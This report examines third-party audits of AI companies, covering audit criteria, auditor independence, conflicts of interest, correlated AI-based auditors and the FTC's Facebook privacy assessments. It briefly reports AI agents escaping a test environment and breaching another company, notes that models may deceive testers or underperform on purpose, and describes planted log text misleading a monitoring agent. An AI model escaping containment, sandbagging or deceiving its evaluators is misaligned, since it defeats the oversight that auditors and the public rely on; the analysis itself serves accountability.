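# Third-party audits of AI companies: standards, accreditation and the independence of auditors

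## What a third-party AI audit is and what it depends on

In a third-party audit of an AI company, an organisation that is neither the company nor its customer checks the company's systems or practices against written requirements. Accountants check company accounts in the same way, and inspectors check factories and aircraft. The debate about AI audits is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and about harms ranging from model theft to large cyberattacks. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

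When an outside firm states that an AI company's safety practices are sound, most readers cannot repeat the firm's work to check. They have to judge the statement by what the firm examined, what it compared the company with, who gave it access, who paid it, and what would have happened if it had found something bad.

### The basic terms

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a list of definitions from two international standards organisations. It defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. A note to the definition adds that the requirements must be set before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what information to collect. These requirements, called the audit criteria, can come from a law, a published standard or the company's own policy.

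An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. Its results may serve as evidence in an audit, but a test score alone does not show whether a company kept to its rules. Published work often fails to distinguish evaluations from audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI "system integration" audits, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied widely, so they resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

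Checks also differ by who makes them. In a first-party check, the company examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest, as a purchaser does; ISO/IEC also put regulators who act for consumers in this class. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who runs an internal audit under the company's control is still doing a first-party check, so an audit that a press release calls "external" may not be a third-party audit. ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is freedom from bias and conflicts of interest. An audit firm that no AI company owns or directs can still lack impartiality because it wants to be hired again. Most writing on AI audits uses "independence" for both, and this broader sense is what matters to readers.

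Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI. Certification is an auditing body's written statement that a company or product meets a standard; by itself it carries no legal guarantee. Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body above the auditors, that an auditing body is competent and impartial.

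### One audit from start to finish

Tarnfield, an invented company, trains a frontier model and states publicly that it protects the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without Tarnfield's safeguards. Tarnfield hires an audit firm to confirm its claim.

They begin with scope. Tarnfield proposes an audit of its production servers, the machines that answer customers. But copies of the weights are also stored on a research cluster, in backups and with a cloud provider, and a thief will go for the easiest copy. An auditor who knows how AI companies work asks for a list of every copy. An unqualified auditor accepts the proposal, and one who hopes for another contract may accept it knowing what it leaves out. The conclusion will be true of the production servers but nearly worthless for judging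 whether the weights could be stolen. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone examines a part and draws a conclusion about the whole.

An auditor also needs criteria, and "protects from theft" is too vague to be one. It doesn't specify whether the threat is a careless employee, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service, or how much protection is enough. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, raise a similar difficulty when they ask whether an AI system should pass at 50%, 80%, 81% or some other threshold. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy for managing catastrophic risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe three ways to audit against one. The auditor can apply the text as written,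 translate it into specific controls and check each, or translate it into processes and grade how mature each is.

Suppose Tarnfield's framework promises to "limit access" to the weights. An auditor who found 400 people with access couldn't definitely say the company had broken that promise. The framework could instead state a control that evidence could contradict, such as a rule that at most 40 named employees can read the weights and that two managers must approve each of them.

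Even a precise rule can be inadequate. Homewood and colleagues distinguish between a compliance review, in which auditors check whether the company follows its framework, and an adequacy review, in which they check whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risk. Tarnfield could keep to its limit of 40 while an intruder breaks in through an unpatched server. Readers who mistake a compliance finding for an adequacy finding will believe they have more assurance than the auditor gave them.

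The auditor also needs access. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources of information into structural (such as organisation charts and published policies), procedural (such as internal reports), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as monitoring systems and code). The auditor can learn from charts and internal reports that Tarnfield has a rule and has written about following it, but has to look at the live permission system to see who can read the weights today.

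Tarnfield has a good reason to hesitate, because telling an auditor how the defences work creates another way for someone to get past them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020. They propose fairly ordinary remedies: logging every file the reviewer opens, using supervised reading rooms, and dividing the work so that no single reviewer sees everything.

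The depth of access an auditor needs depends on what it is trying to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make, and its depth of access to the audited model. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a model treated two groups. Access to the model's internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. The first hidden layer of access mattered most in catching lies by four large language models.

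These were all simulations, the first two on small classifiers built for the purpose, and none concerned a company's security. Still, the result on swapped answers fits Tarnfield's case. An auditor can check the logs that Tarnfield selected and exported for consistency, but needs access to the system itself to find out whether they are genuine.

In practice, access can be much more limited. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

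Once access is settled, the auditor gathers evidence. Suppose the permission system lists 63 accounts that can read the weights. Forty belong to the approved employees, and the other 23 belong to contractors, people who have left, and an automated backup service. A novice may count only people and overlook the backup service, which an attacker would look for. Interviews can help, though Homewood and colleagues note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer what they never told senior management and sometimes censor themselves. An auditor can also hire people to attempt a break-in, a practice called penetration testing. Brundage and colleagues draw the lesson from it that creative attackers combine small weaknesses that a checklist misses.

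The evidence also supports weaker conclusions about the future than about the past. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. The auditor can verify who had access to the weights last year, but can at best find it plausible that nobody will steal them next year. The phrase "protects from theft" makes both kinds of claim at once.

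The auditor should find that Tarnfield broke its rule, since 63 accounts have access and the limit is 40. An auditor beholden to Tarnfield could avoid that finding by recording the 23 extra accounts as an "opportunity for improvement", or by letting Tarnfield delete them over a weekend and then reporting that 40 accounts have access. Every sentence in such a report could be accurate. Companies do need a chance to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues want a formal step for it, but without outside rules the auditor and the company can easily move from correcting errors to negotiating the verdict.

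An audit's usefulness also depends on who sees the report. Homewood and colleagues list options ranging from no disclosure, to acknowledging only that a review took place, to a detailed report with follow-up actions. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version that states the scope and level of assurance. If Tarnfield controls publication, it can truthfully announce that an independent firm reviewed its weight security, whatever the firm found.

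Finally, an audit depends on what follows from its findings. Tarnfield might carry on as before, or it might delay releasing its next model until it has closed the 23 accounts. If Tarnfield is certified, the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If nothing happens, all Tarnfield gets for its fee is a statement on its website that it was audited. The "minimalist" option that Homewood and colleagues offer as the low end for voluntary reviews comes close to this. A large accounting firm reads structural documents and compares them with the framework as written, and the company publicly acknowledges the review and delays nothing. A company that chose this option could still truthfully say that a third party had reviewed its compliance.

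### The parts a working regime needs

Tarnfield's audit could go wrong at any of these steps, and a conscientious audit firm could prevent only some of the failures by itself. A regime that outsiders can rely on needs seven parts:

- Agreed criteria: requirements written before the audit, exact enough that a fact can show a breach, and strict enough that meeting them reduces the risk.
- Competent auditors: people who know where the weights are likely to leak, or how a model test can mislead.
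- Someone who approves and removes auditors: a body that can refuse a poor auditor entry and strike off a dishonest one.
- Access: the right to see live systems, records and staff, under terms that keep the secrets safe.
- Independence: no payment, career prospect or need for the company's goodwill that depends on the verdict.
- Readers who receive the report: people outside the audited team who get enough detail to act on it.
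- A consequence for a bad finding: something the company would rather avoid, such as a delayed release or a lost certificate.

Accreditation depends on standards, because a body that approves auditors cannot test their competence until someone has settled what they are to check. Faveri and colleagues warn that when several organisations compete to train and certify AI auditors, each has a reason to do it faster and more cheaply, and quality falls. They want policymakers to set a minimum standard. Brundage and colleagues go further and propose an "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in the growth of auditing, though this proposal would also constrain them.

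Auditors with more access to a company tend to be less independent of it. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators who have deep access to the companies, to a large body of third-party auditors who have less access but more independence. An embedded evaluator sees more but also has more to lose if the company withdraws that access.

### Why publishing more cannot replace an audit

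Making companies publish their evidence for anyone to check could help thieves, though it would be simpler than an audit. In Tarnfield's case, an outsider checking the claim needs a full account of who can reach the weights, through which software and past which alarms, and a thief needs the same information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as one reason for using outside evaluators that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. A company has an interest in making that argument, but the point about theft holds whether or not one trusts the company.

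Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more, but they give further reasons why public information will fall short. Companies may run their most dangerous models only internally, where the public cannot test them. As systems grow more complex, their final output reveals less about how they produced it. More capable models may also deceive their testers or underperform on purpose. And much of the evidence takes an expert to interpret, even when it is public.

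Much of the evidence behind an audit can stay hidden from the public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had extensive access to non-public data when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

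*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Fuller publication would have helped here, since admitting that an estimate was uncertain seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret. But it would not have exposed the evidence behind the estimate, for which the public must rely almost entirely on METR's judgement.

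Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another source said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. A reader cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph protects intellectual property or hides something embarrassing.

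Readers of an audit therefore rely on the auditor instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the auditor deserves more trust. Publishing the terms of the audit helps readers judge whether it does. These terms include the audit's scope and criteria, the access the auditor asked for and did not get, who paid, and whether redactions affected the conclusion. A company can usually disclose them without helping a thief or a competitor.

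### Evidence on whether auditors can be trusted

Whether auditors deserve that trust is partly a question of fact, and the evidence is uneven. Theory predicts when an auditor will slant a report, but it cannot show how often this happens. Case histories, such as the privacy assessments of Facebook that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered, show in detail how audits fail. They over-represent failure, since few people investigate an audit that went well. Experiments and statistics from other industries are the strongest evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor, because they compare auditors under different arrangements, though whether the results carry over to AI still has to be argued. Audits of AI companies and products are the most directly relevant evidence, but so far they are few and recent. The texts of standards and laws show what auditors must do, but not whether they do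 it.

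## Why an auditor may favour the company that pays it

Tarnfield's auditor has found that 63 accounts can read the model's weights, though the company's own rule allows 40, and must decide what to write in its report. Tarnfield chose this firm, pays its fee and can replace it next year. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and most of the theory of auditor independence comes from financial auditing. Economists have worked out what an auditor loses by being candid and what it risks by being lenient. Psychologists doubt that most auditors weigh these consciously.

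### Future fees and other clients

DeAngelo's argument in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), retold in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986), starts from the cost of getting to know a client. An auditor spends much of the first year learning how a company works, so later audits cost less. Firms competing for a new client pass on the expected savings by bidding less than the first audit will cost them, a practice known as low-balling. The winner recovers the money by charging more than the work costs in later years. DeAngelo calls this surplus a client-specific quasi-rent because it lasts only as long as the client stays.

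By the time Tarnfield's auditor writes its report, it has already taken the first-year loss, and nothing it writes can change that. Its surplus is still to come, and Tarnfield has bargaining power because it can take that surplus away by changing auditors.

In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. If an auditor would discover a breach like Tarnfield's 80% of the time and report half of what it discovered, that probability would be 40%. A financial stake in the client can make an auditor less likely to report a breach, however skilled the auditor is.

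The surplus from other clients, by contrast, gives the auditor a reason to report the breach. If Tarnfield's auditor hides it and someone finds out, the auditor's other clients may leave too. Their future fees act as a "collateral bond", a deposit that the auditor forfeits if caught. A firm with many clients has more to lose, so DeAngelo expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones.

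Simunic and Stein noted that nobody had yet shown empirically that auditors' costs fall much with experience of a client. The link between a larger bond and a better chance of discovering a breach also seemed vague to them. The second point matters for AI because a large accounting firm could have a great deal to lose and still not think of checking Tarnfield's backup service.

### What candour costs in one invented case

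Suppose Tarnfield pays its auditor $2m a year and the auditor expects to keep Tarnfield as a client for five more years, for a total of $10m. If an adverse report raises the chance of dismissal by 40 percentage points, issuing an honest one costs the auditor an expected $4m in fees.

Leniency is also risky, since someone may later discover that the auditor knew about the extra accounts. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the $4m gained from leniency outweighs the expected loss unless exposure would cost the auditor more than $80m. If a regulator sends a second team to repeat a sample of audits, a practice called back-checking, and the chance of exposure rises to 25%, that threshold falls to $16m. Economists tried back-checks on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, together with a change in who paid them.

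This calculation counts fees, but DeAngelo's argument is about the surplus, meaning the fee minus the cost of carrying out the audit. If each later audit costs $1.4m to carry out, the auditor stands to lose only $0.6m a year, or $3m in all. Reporting candidly then costs the auditor $1.2m, and the two break-even figures fall to $24m and $4.8m. Discounting future years would lower them further, while including consulting work that the auditor hopes to sell to Tarnfield would raise them.

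The sum also treats the firm as one person. A partner whose bonus depends on the Tarnfield account bears most of the loss if the account goes, while the whole firm bears the damage from a scandal, perhaps after that partner has retired. The sum leaves out professional pride too, which keeps many people honest when leniency would earn them more.

The largest thing the auditor's calculation leaves out is the harm to everyone else. If a thief copies the weights through one of the 23 extra accounts, the damage matters to the auditor only to the extent that it leads to lawsuits or lost business for the auditor. The choice that is best for the auditor can therefore be very bad for the people relying on the report.

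### Shopping for a favourable report

A company can get a flattering report even from honest auditors if it can choose which report to publish. Suppose each of three firms has a 20% chance of overlooking Tarnfield's extra accounts, and their mistakes are unrelated. Tarnfield's chance of a clean report is 20% if it hires one firm, but 49% if it hires all three and publishes only the report it likes best.

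Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this problem for credit rating agencies, firms that grade how likely a bond or similar investment is to default. The company selling the investment, the issuer, usually pays for the rating. In their model, the agencies report their findings truthfully. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises their result that noisier information gives issuers more opportunity to shop around for ratings and take advantage of naive buyers. Vague audit criteria should have a similar effect in AI, since honest auditors will disagree more about whether a company has met them.

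Bolton and colleagues built a model in which agencies can also misreport what they find. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad. An agency posts its fee, receives a private signal that is right more often than not, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants that rating published. Some investors allow for the agency's motives, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment defaults, the agency's reputation suffers.

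Over a broad range of assumptions, investors as a whole do worse with two rating agencies than with one. A second rating could tell them more, but it also gives the issuer another chance to get a good one, and data on bond ratings fit that prediction. Agencies in the model inflate ratings more for large or repeat customers and in boom times, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to expose an inflated rating.

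In the model, agencies have no reason to inflate a rating if issuers must pay before they learn it. Issuers can still withhold a rating they dislike, however, unless they are required to disclose every rating. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency sure of its fee may put less effort into getting the rating right, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

The comparison between rating agencies and AI auditors is weakest on reputation. Investors notice when a bond defaults, but a thief can copy model weights undetected, and a poorly controlled model may do no visible harm for years. An AI auditor's mistakes would probably come to light later than a rating agency's, if at all, so the risk to its reputation would do less to deter it from favouring its client.

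### Bias that the auditor does not notice

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, think this is too cynical about most professionals. They describe a process of "moral seduction", in which pressures to slant a conclusion build up so gradually that auditors don't notice them. These auditors believe that their reports are fair and that outsiders exaggerate the problem. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, had already concluded that psychological independence is impossible while a company's management hires and pays the auditor.

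Unnoticed bias can affect an audit only where there is some ambiguity, and Tarnfield's rule that "40 named employees" may read the weights leaves plenty. An auditor could decide that an automated backup service is not an employee, that contractors fall under a different policy, and that former staff no longer count because they have returned their laptops. Each reading is arguable, and an auditor who hopes to find compliance will probably stop looking once there is an excuse for each account.

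Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors favour the company that hires them. They studied 139 professional auditors, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five accounting problems that the rules didn't clearly settle and said whether they would accept the company's treatment of each. Half were told that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company accepted 29% of the treatments, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. They also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

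The effect is modest, and the cases were hypothetical, so no real client would leave and no court would review the answers. But a single line about who had hired them was enough to shift the auditors' judgements, even though they had reason to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

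Another experiment in the same paper suggests that people believe their own slanted judgements. In it, 112 paid participants played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. After giving public advice, each agent privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth, and earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3m of an expert panel's valuation. These private estimates still favoured the agent's own side. A $3 reward is only a small incentive to be honest, but agents who had deliberately lied in public would have had no reason to continue lying in private.

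If bias is mostly calculated, larger fines and more frequent back-checks should reduce it by making a biased report riskier for the auditor. They should do less against bias that auditors don't notice, because an auditor who believes a report is fair doesn't expect to be caught. Back-checks could still help by showing auditors that colleagues read the same evidence differently. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company should help with both kinds of bias.

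In their 2006 article, Moore and colleagues also suggest why companies still pay their own auditors after so many scandals. They describe a cycle in which well-organised firms lobby for rules that suit them and justify those rules on other grounds. Eventually the firms overreach and cause losses that provoke a backlash, but they regain their influence once the anger fades. In June 2000, the US securities regulator proposed limiting the consulting that audit firms could sell to the companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard, and the final rule mostly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years but lets the same firm stay. This example covers one industry in one country, so it illustrates the cycle but is weak evidence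 for it.

### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of the company-pays model reply that clients are paying for the auditor's reputation. Investors cannot watch an audit, so, as Simunic and Stein point out, they judge it by the reputation of the firm that did it. An honest company should therefore be willing to pay more for a report from a firm known to be strict. A firm caught giving one client an undeservedly good report would make its reports less valuable to its other clients.

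Two studies offer evidence for this reply. *How Independent Are the Independent Auditors?* covers 1,800 audits by the eight largest US accounting firms from 1971 to 1973. The auditor expressed a substantive reservation about the accounts in 14% of these audits. Only 23 of the 600 companies changed auditors in that period, and most of those had outgrown a small audit firm. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) compares how auditors treated larger and smaller clients. Among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive. Larger clients also generally had less room to adjust their reported earnings.

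These findings are evidence against the view that auditors do whatever their biggest clients want. But they don't show how many reservations the auditors should have expressed. An auditor may also give way to a threat of dismissal and keep the client, in which case the figures on switching won't show the threat's effect.

Reputation keeps an auditor honest only if someone discovers that a report was wrong, soon enough to matter, and can tell that the auditor was at fault and not just unlucky. The auditor must also have other clients to lose, and those clients must want a strict auditor. If they privately prefer a lenient one, a rumour of leniency brings in business. A good reputation must also earn more than a bad one, because an auditor whose competitors have driven its fees down to cost has little future profit to lose. Even a valuable reputation may not keep an auditor honest indefinitely.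 Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet in which a rating agency builds trust with accurate ratings and later exploits it by selling inflated ones.

Theory alone cannot show which force is stronger. In the Tarnfield example, an auditor who would lose $50m if exposed does better by being lenient if the chance of exposure is 5%, but by being candid if it is 25%. Theory cannot show what the true chance is, how many existing audit reports are slanted, or by how much.

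### Pressures particular to AI auditing

An auditor of frontier AI companies has very few potential clients. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats spreading fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. In the fee example, candour costs the auditor 40% of the value of one client. Suppose all clients are worth the same to the auditor, and being exposed as lenient would lose it every other client but nothing else. At a 5% chance of exposure, leniency costs an average of 5% of the other clients' total value, so the auditor needs more than eight other clients before candour pays, whatever the fee. An auditor that worked for all six companies that Stan reported had agreed to hire an auditor would have only five others. At a 25% chance of exposure, two others would be enough.

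This incentive may be weaker for a large accounting firm, because a poor audit could drive away some of its thousands of clients outside AI, though it is hard to say how many would leave over a poor audit of model security. It may also be weaker if only a handful of firms can do the work, since an AI company may then struggle to replace an auditor it dislikes, which lowers the 40%. A specialist firm that audits only frontier developers has the weakest protection against the incentive, but may well be the most competent to do the job.

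Access to a company's models can matter more to an auditor than the fee. An evaluator's staff, funders and readers value it partly because it sees models before release, and the developer decides whether it will see the next one. An evaluator that charges no fee also depends on the company's goodwill, so paying auditors from an independent fund would not remove the problem. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. A company can put pressure on an evaluator without making threats, because it can invite a friendlier one next time.

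Some experts may own shares in the company they are auditing. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and someone who leaves to become an auditor may keep them. Suppose a reviewer still holds $3m of Tarnfield stock, and a bad report would cut its value by 5%. Publishing it would cost the reviewer $150,000, even if the audit firm had no stake in the company. Shares in a competitor would instead give the reviewer a reason to be harsh. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of such financial relationships to be mandatory. Until it is, readers of a report will find it hard to know how common the problem is.

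Staff also move between laboratories and auditors. A reviewer who hopes for a job at the laboratory being audited has a reason to be lenient, and one who used to work there may be judging friends, or controls he or she designed. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman cite earlier evidence that personal ties are likely to bias judgement even when no money is involved. But former insiders also know where model weights are most likely to leak. In a field this small, a strict ban on past connections could exclude many of the people able to do the work, so proposed conflict-of-interest rules tend to rely on waiting periods.

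### When the auditor uses a related AI model

An auditor free of all these pressures could still miss what the company missed if both rely on the same AI model. Suppose Tarnfield uses an AI agent to watch its permission logs, and the auditor checks them with an agent built on the same model. Text that an attacker has planted in a log to mislead Tarnfield's agent will tend to mislead the auditor's agent too.

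Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turned this worry into a mathematical model. If each of two systems misses a share p of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss p² + ρp(1 − p). They also borrowed a formula from survey sampling, in which n auditors with correlated misses are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With each system missing 20% of faults, the formulas give these results:

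| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the company's misses that the auditor catches | Independent opinions from ten such auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 1 |

If the correlation is 0.5, each extra auditor brings the total closer to the equivalent of two independent opinions but never above it, and if the correlation is 1, the auditor adds nothing to the total.

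Using different vendors may help less than hoped. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The judges scored generated outputs, so the figure may not apply to audits.

The formula behind "worth two opinions" measures only how much the auditors' average result varies, not how often they all miss the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with two versions of their model. In both versions, each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and any two reviewers both miss 4.9%. If shared technology makes some faults invisible to every reviewer, nine reviewers all miss 4.6%. If some faults are merely harder to find than others, nine reviewers all miss only 0.9%. The two versions give the same results for pairs of reviewers, so telling them apart would require testing panels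 of three or more.

The same model underlies Ghanem and Al-Bander's proposal to grade independence instead of declaring an auditor independent or not. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence is to tamper with. The lowest of the three grades is the overall grade. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it used the company's own AI model and relied on the company's account of events.

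One set of calculations compares several audit arrangements, assuming that each system misses 10% of faults. An outside firm using the same model family as the audited company would find and report 8.9% of the faults that the company's system missed. Altered logs are an exception, because tamper-evident records expose them by other means. An internal team with different technology and well-protected records would find and report at least 51.6% of the missed faults of every kind.

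These figures come from a model, and its authors chose the inputs. The 8.9% is an assumed 9.9% chance of catching a fault multiplied by an assumed 90% chance of reporting it. For an internal team using the company's model family, the equivalent figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as two of the assumptions vary. The model also excludes anything that human auditors discover for themselves. Even within the model, the overall grade can mislead. That internal team gets a 1 but outperforms an arrangement with a 2 on all three counts, which reaches 45.8% in its worst case.

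Whatever the exact numbers, a reader needs to know which AI systems the auditor used, as well as who paid for the audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander cap the technology grade at 1 if either side refuses to disclose its models, on the rule that "unknown is not independent".

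## The Facebook privacy assessments ordered by the FTC

Since 2012, Facebook has had to hire outside assessors to check its privacy practices, under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. In April 2017 its assessor, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), reported that the company's privacy controls were working. By then, Facebook's executives had known for sixteen months that data about its users had gone to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Much of the explanation for how this happened is in the order, some of the correspondence and a redacted version of PwC's report, all of which are now public.

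### What the order required

The FTC published its complaint in November 2011. According to the FTC's later *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the complaint alleged that Facebook let users restrict who saw their information but still shared it with the developers of outside apps. The complaint also alleged that Facebook had made some private information public without warning and had left photos and videos accessible after users deleted their accounts.

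Facebook settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC (2012) told a member of the public who wanted a penalty that it had no power to fine Facebook for the alleged conduct. Facebook could face fines if it broke the settlement, so the settlement's effect depended largely on someone checking whether Facebook complied.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" and have an assessor evaluate it, once for the first 180 days and then every two years for twenty years. Facebook chose the assessor, who needed at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection and had to follow the profession's accepted procedures. An FTC official could reject the choice but had to give reasons in writing. Facebook hired PwC under a contract that is not public, so outsiders don't know the fee or other terms.

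Each assessment had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size and kind, and show how they met the order's requirements for a privacy programme. It also had to certify that the controls had worked effectively throughout the period. The order had no provision for cases where the assessor couldn't certify this. It didn't require a list of known privacy incidents, or a check on whether Facebook had obeyed the rest of the order, including its ban on misleading users about what outsiders could see.

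FTC officials made the assessments sound more demanding than that. The FTC (2012) called them "biennial privacy audits" when it announced the final settlement. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) collects other statements from the time. David Vladeck, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, promised that auditors would make sure Facebook and Google kept the commitments in their privacy policies. Jim Kohm, of the FTC's enforcement division, said the agency did not want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures".

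### The data harvest and the assessment dates

An app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected users' information in 2014, when Facebook's rules still allowed it, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018). Facebook tightened the rules later that year. The developer sold the information to Cambridge Analytica, a sale that Facebook's terms prohibited. The number of people affected eventually reached 87 million, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2018), an advocacy group whose complaint had helped bring about the FTC order. In March 2018 EPIC filed a freedom of information request for the assessments, and by April it had a redacted copy of the latest one.

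| Period assessed | Events in the Cambridge Analytica case | What is known of the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2012 to 11 February 2013 | None | Favourable; Facebook sent it to the FTC in April 2013 |
| 12 February 2013 to 11 February 2015 | The app collects the data in 2014 | FTC staff query how it covered companies that Facebook had bought |
| 12 February 2015 to 11 February 2017 | Facebook's executives learn of the misuse in December 2015 | PwC reports on 12 April 2017 that the controls were effective |

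PwC concluded in the report EPIC obtained that Facebook's controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy throughout the two years, as quoted in Associated Press' *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks* (2018). This wording is taken almost directly from the FTC's order.

The dates point to two different failures. By Engadget's chronology, the data was harvested during the period that PwC assessed in 2015, so that assessment should have caught it, not the 2017 report. (EPIC dates the collection from 2014 to 2016, in which case some of it also fell within the later period.) By the time of the 2017 report, PwC didn't need to detect the misuse, because Facebook already knew about it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified that executives learned of it in December 2015, and CBS News reported that the company did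 not tell the affected users at the time. The public version of the 2017 report doesn't show whether Facebook told PwC.

### How Facebook could pass

Facebook largely set the criteria for the assessments that it passed. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) said that nine "assertions", supported by 61 controls, defined its privacy programme. The order permitted this because it required a programme "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and left the design to the company. Facebook said it had adopted a detailed alternative, the Generally Accepted Privacy Principles from the American accountants' institute, as a benchmark, but Gray found that its checklist bore no resemblance to them. The same problem could arise under the new Illinois law, which has auditors check an AI developer against its own framework.

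PwC's assessment was also an attestation. In an attestation, management makes a statement about the company, such as that it controls what app developers can do with users' data, and the assessor gives an opinion on whether the evidence supports it. In an independent examination, the assessor decides what needs checking and gathers the facts directly. Gray quotes a security expert who illustrates the difference with passwords. In an attestation, the assessor confirms that the company has a strong password policy, while in an independent examination, the assessor tries to create an account with a weak password.

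Attestations can be rigorous, but a reader often cannot tell how rigorous one was. PwC tested Facebook's controls, and Gray accepts that a sufficiently detailed attestation "will look very much like an audit". But when auditors report a "test" by "inquiry", they may only have asked employees whether a control works, and redactions hide much of what PwC's tests involved.

In a hypothetical example, one of the controls might have required every developer to accept terms that forbade selling users' data. An assessor could have sampled 100 developers, found that all of them had accepted the terms, and passed the control. The developer who sold data to Cambridge Analytica would have met this requirement too. A company could likewise comply with a real control that didn't adequately protect users' data.

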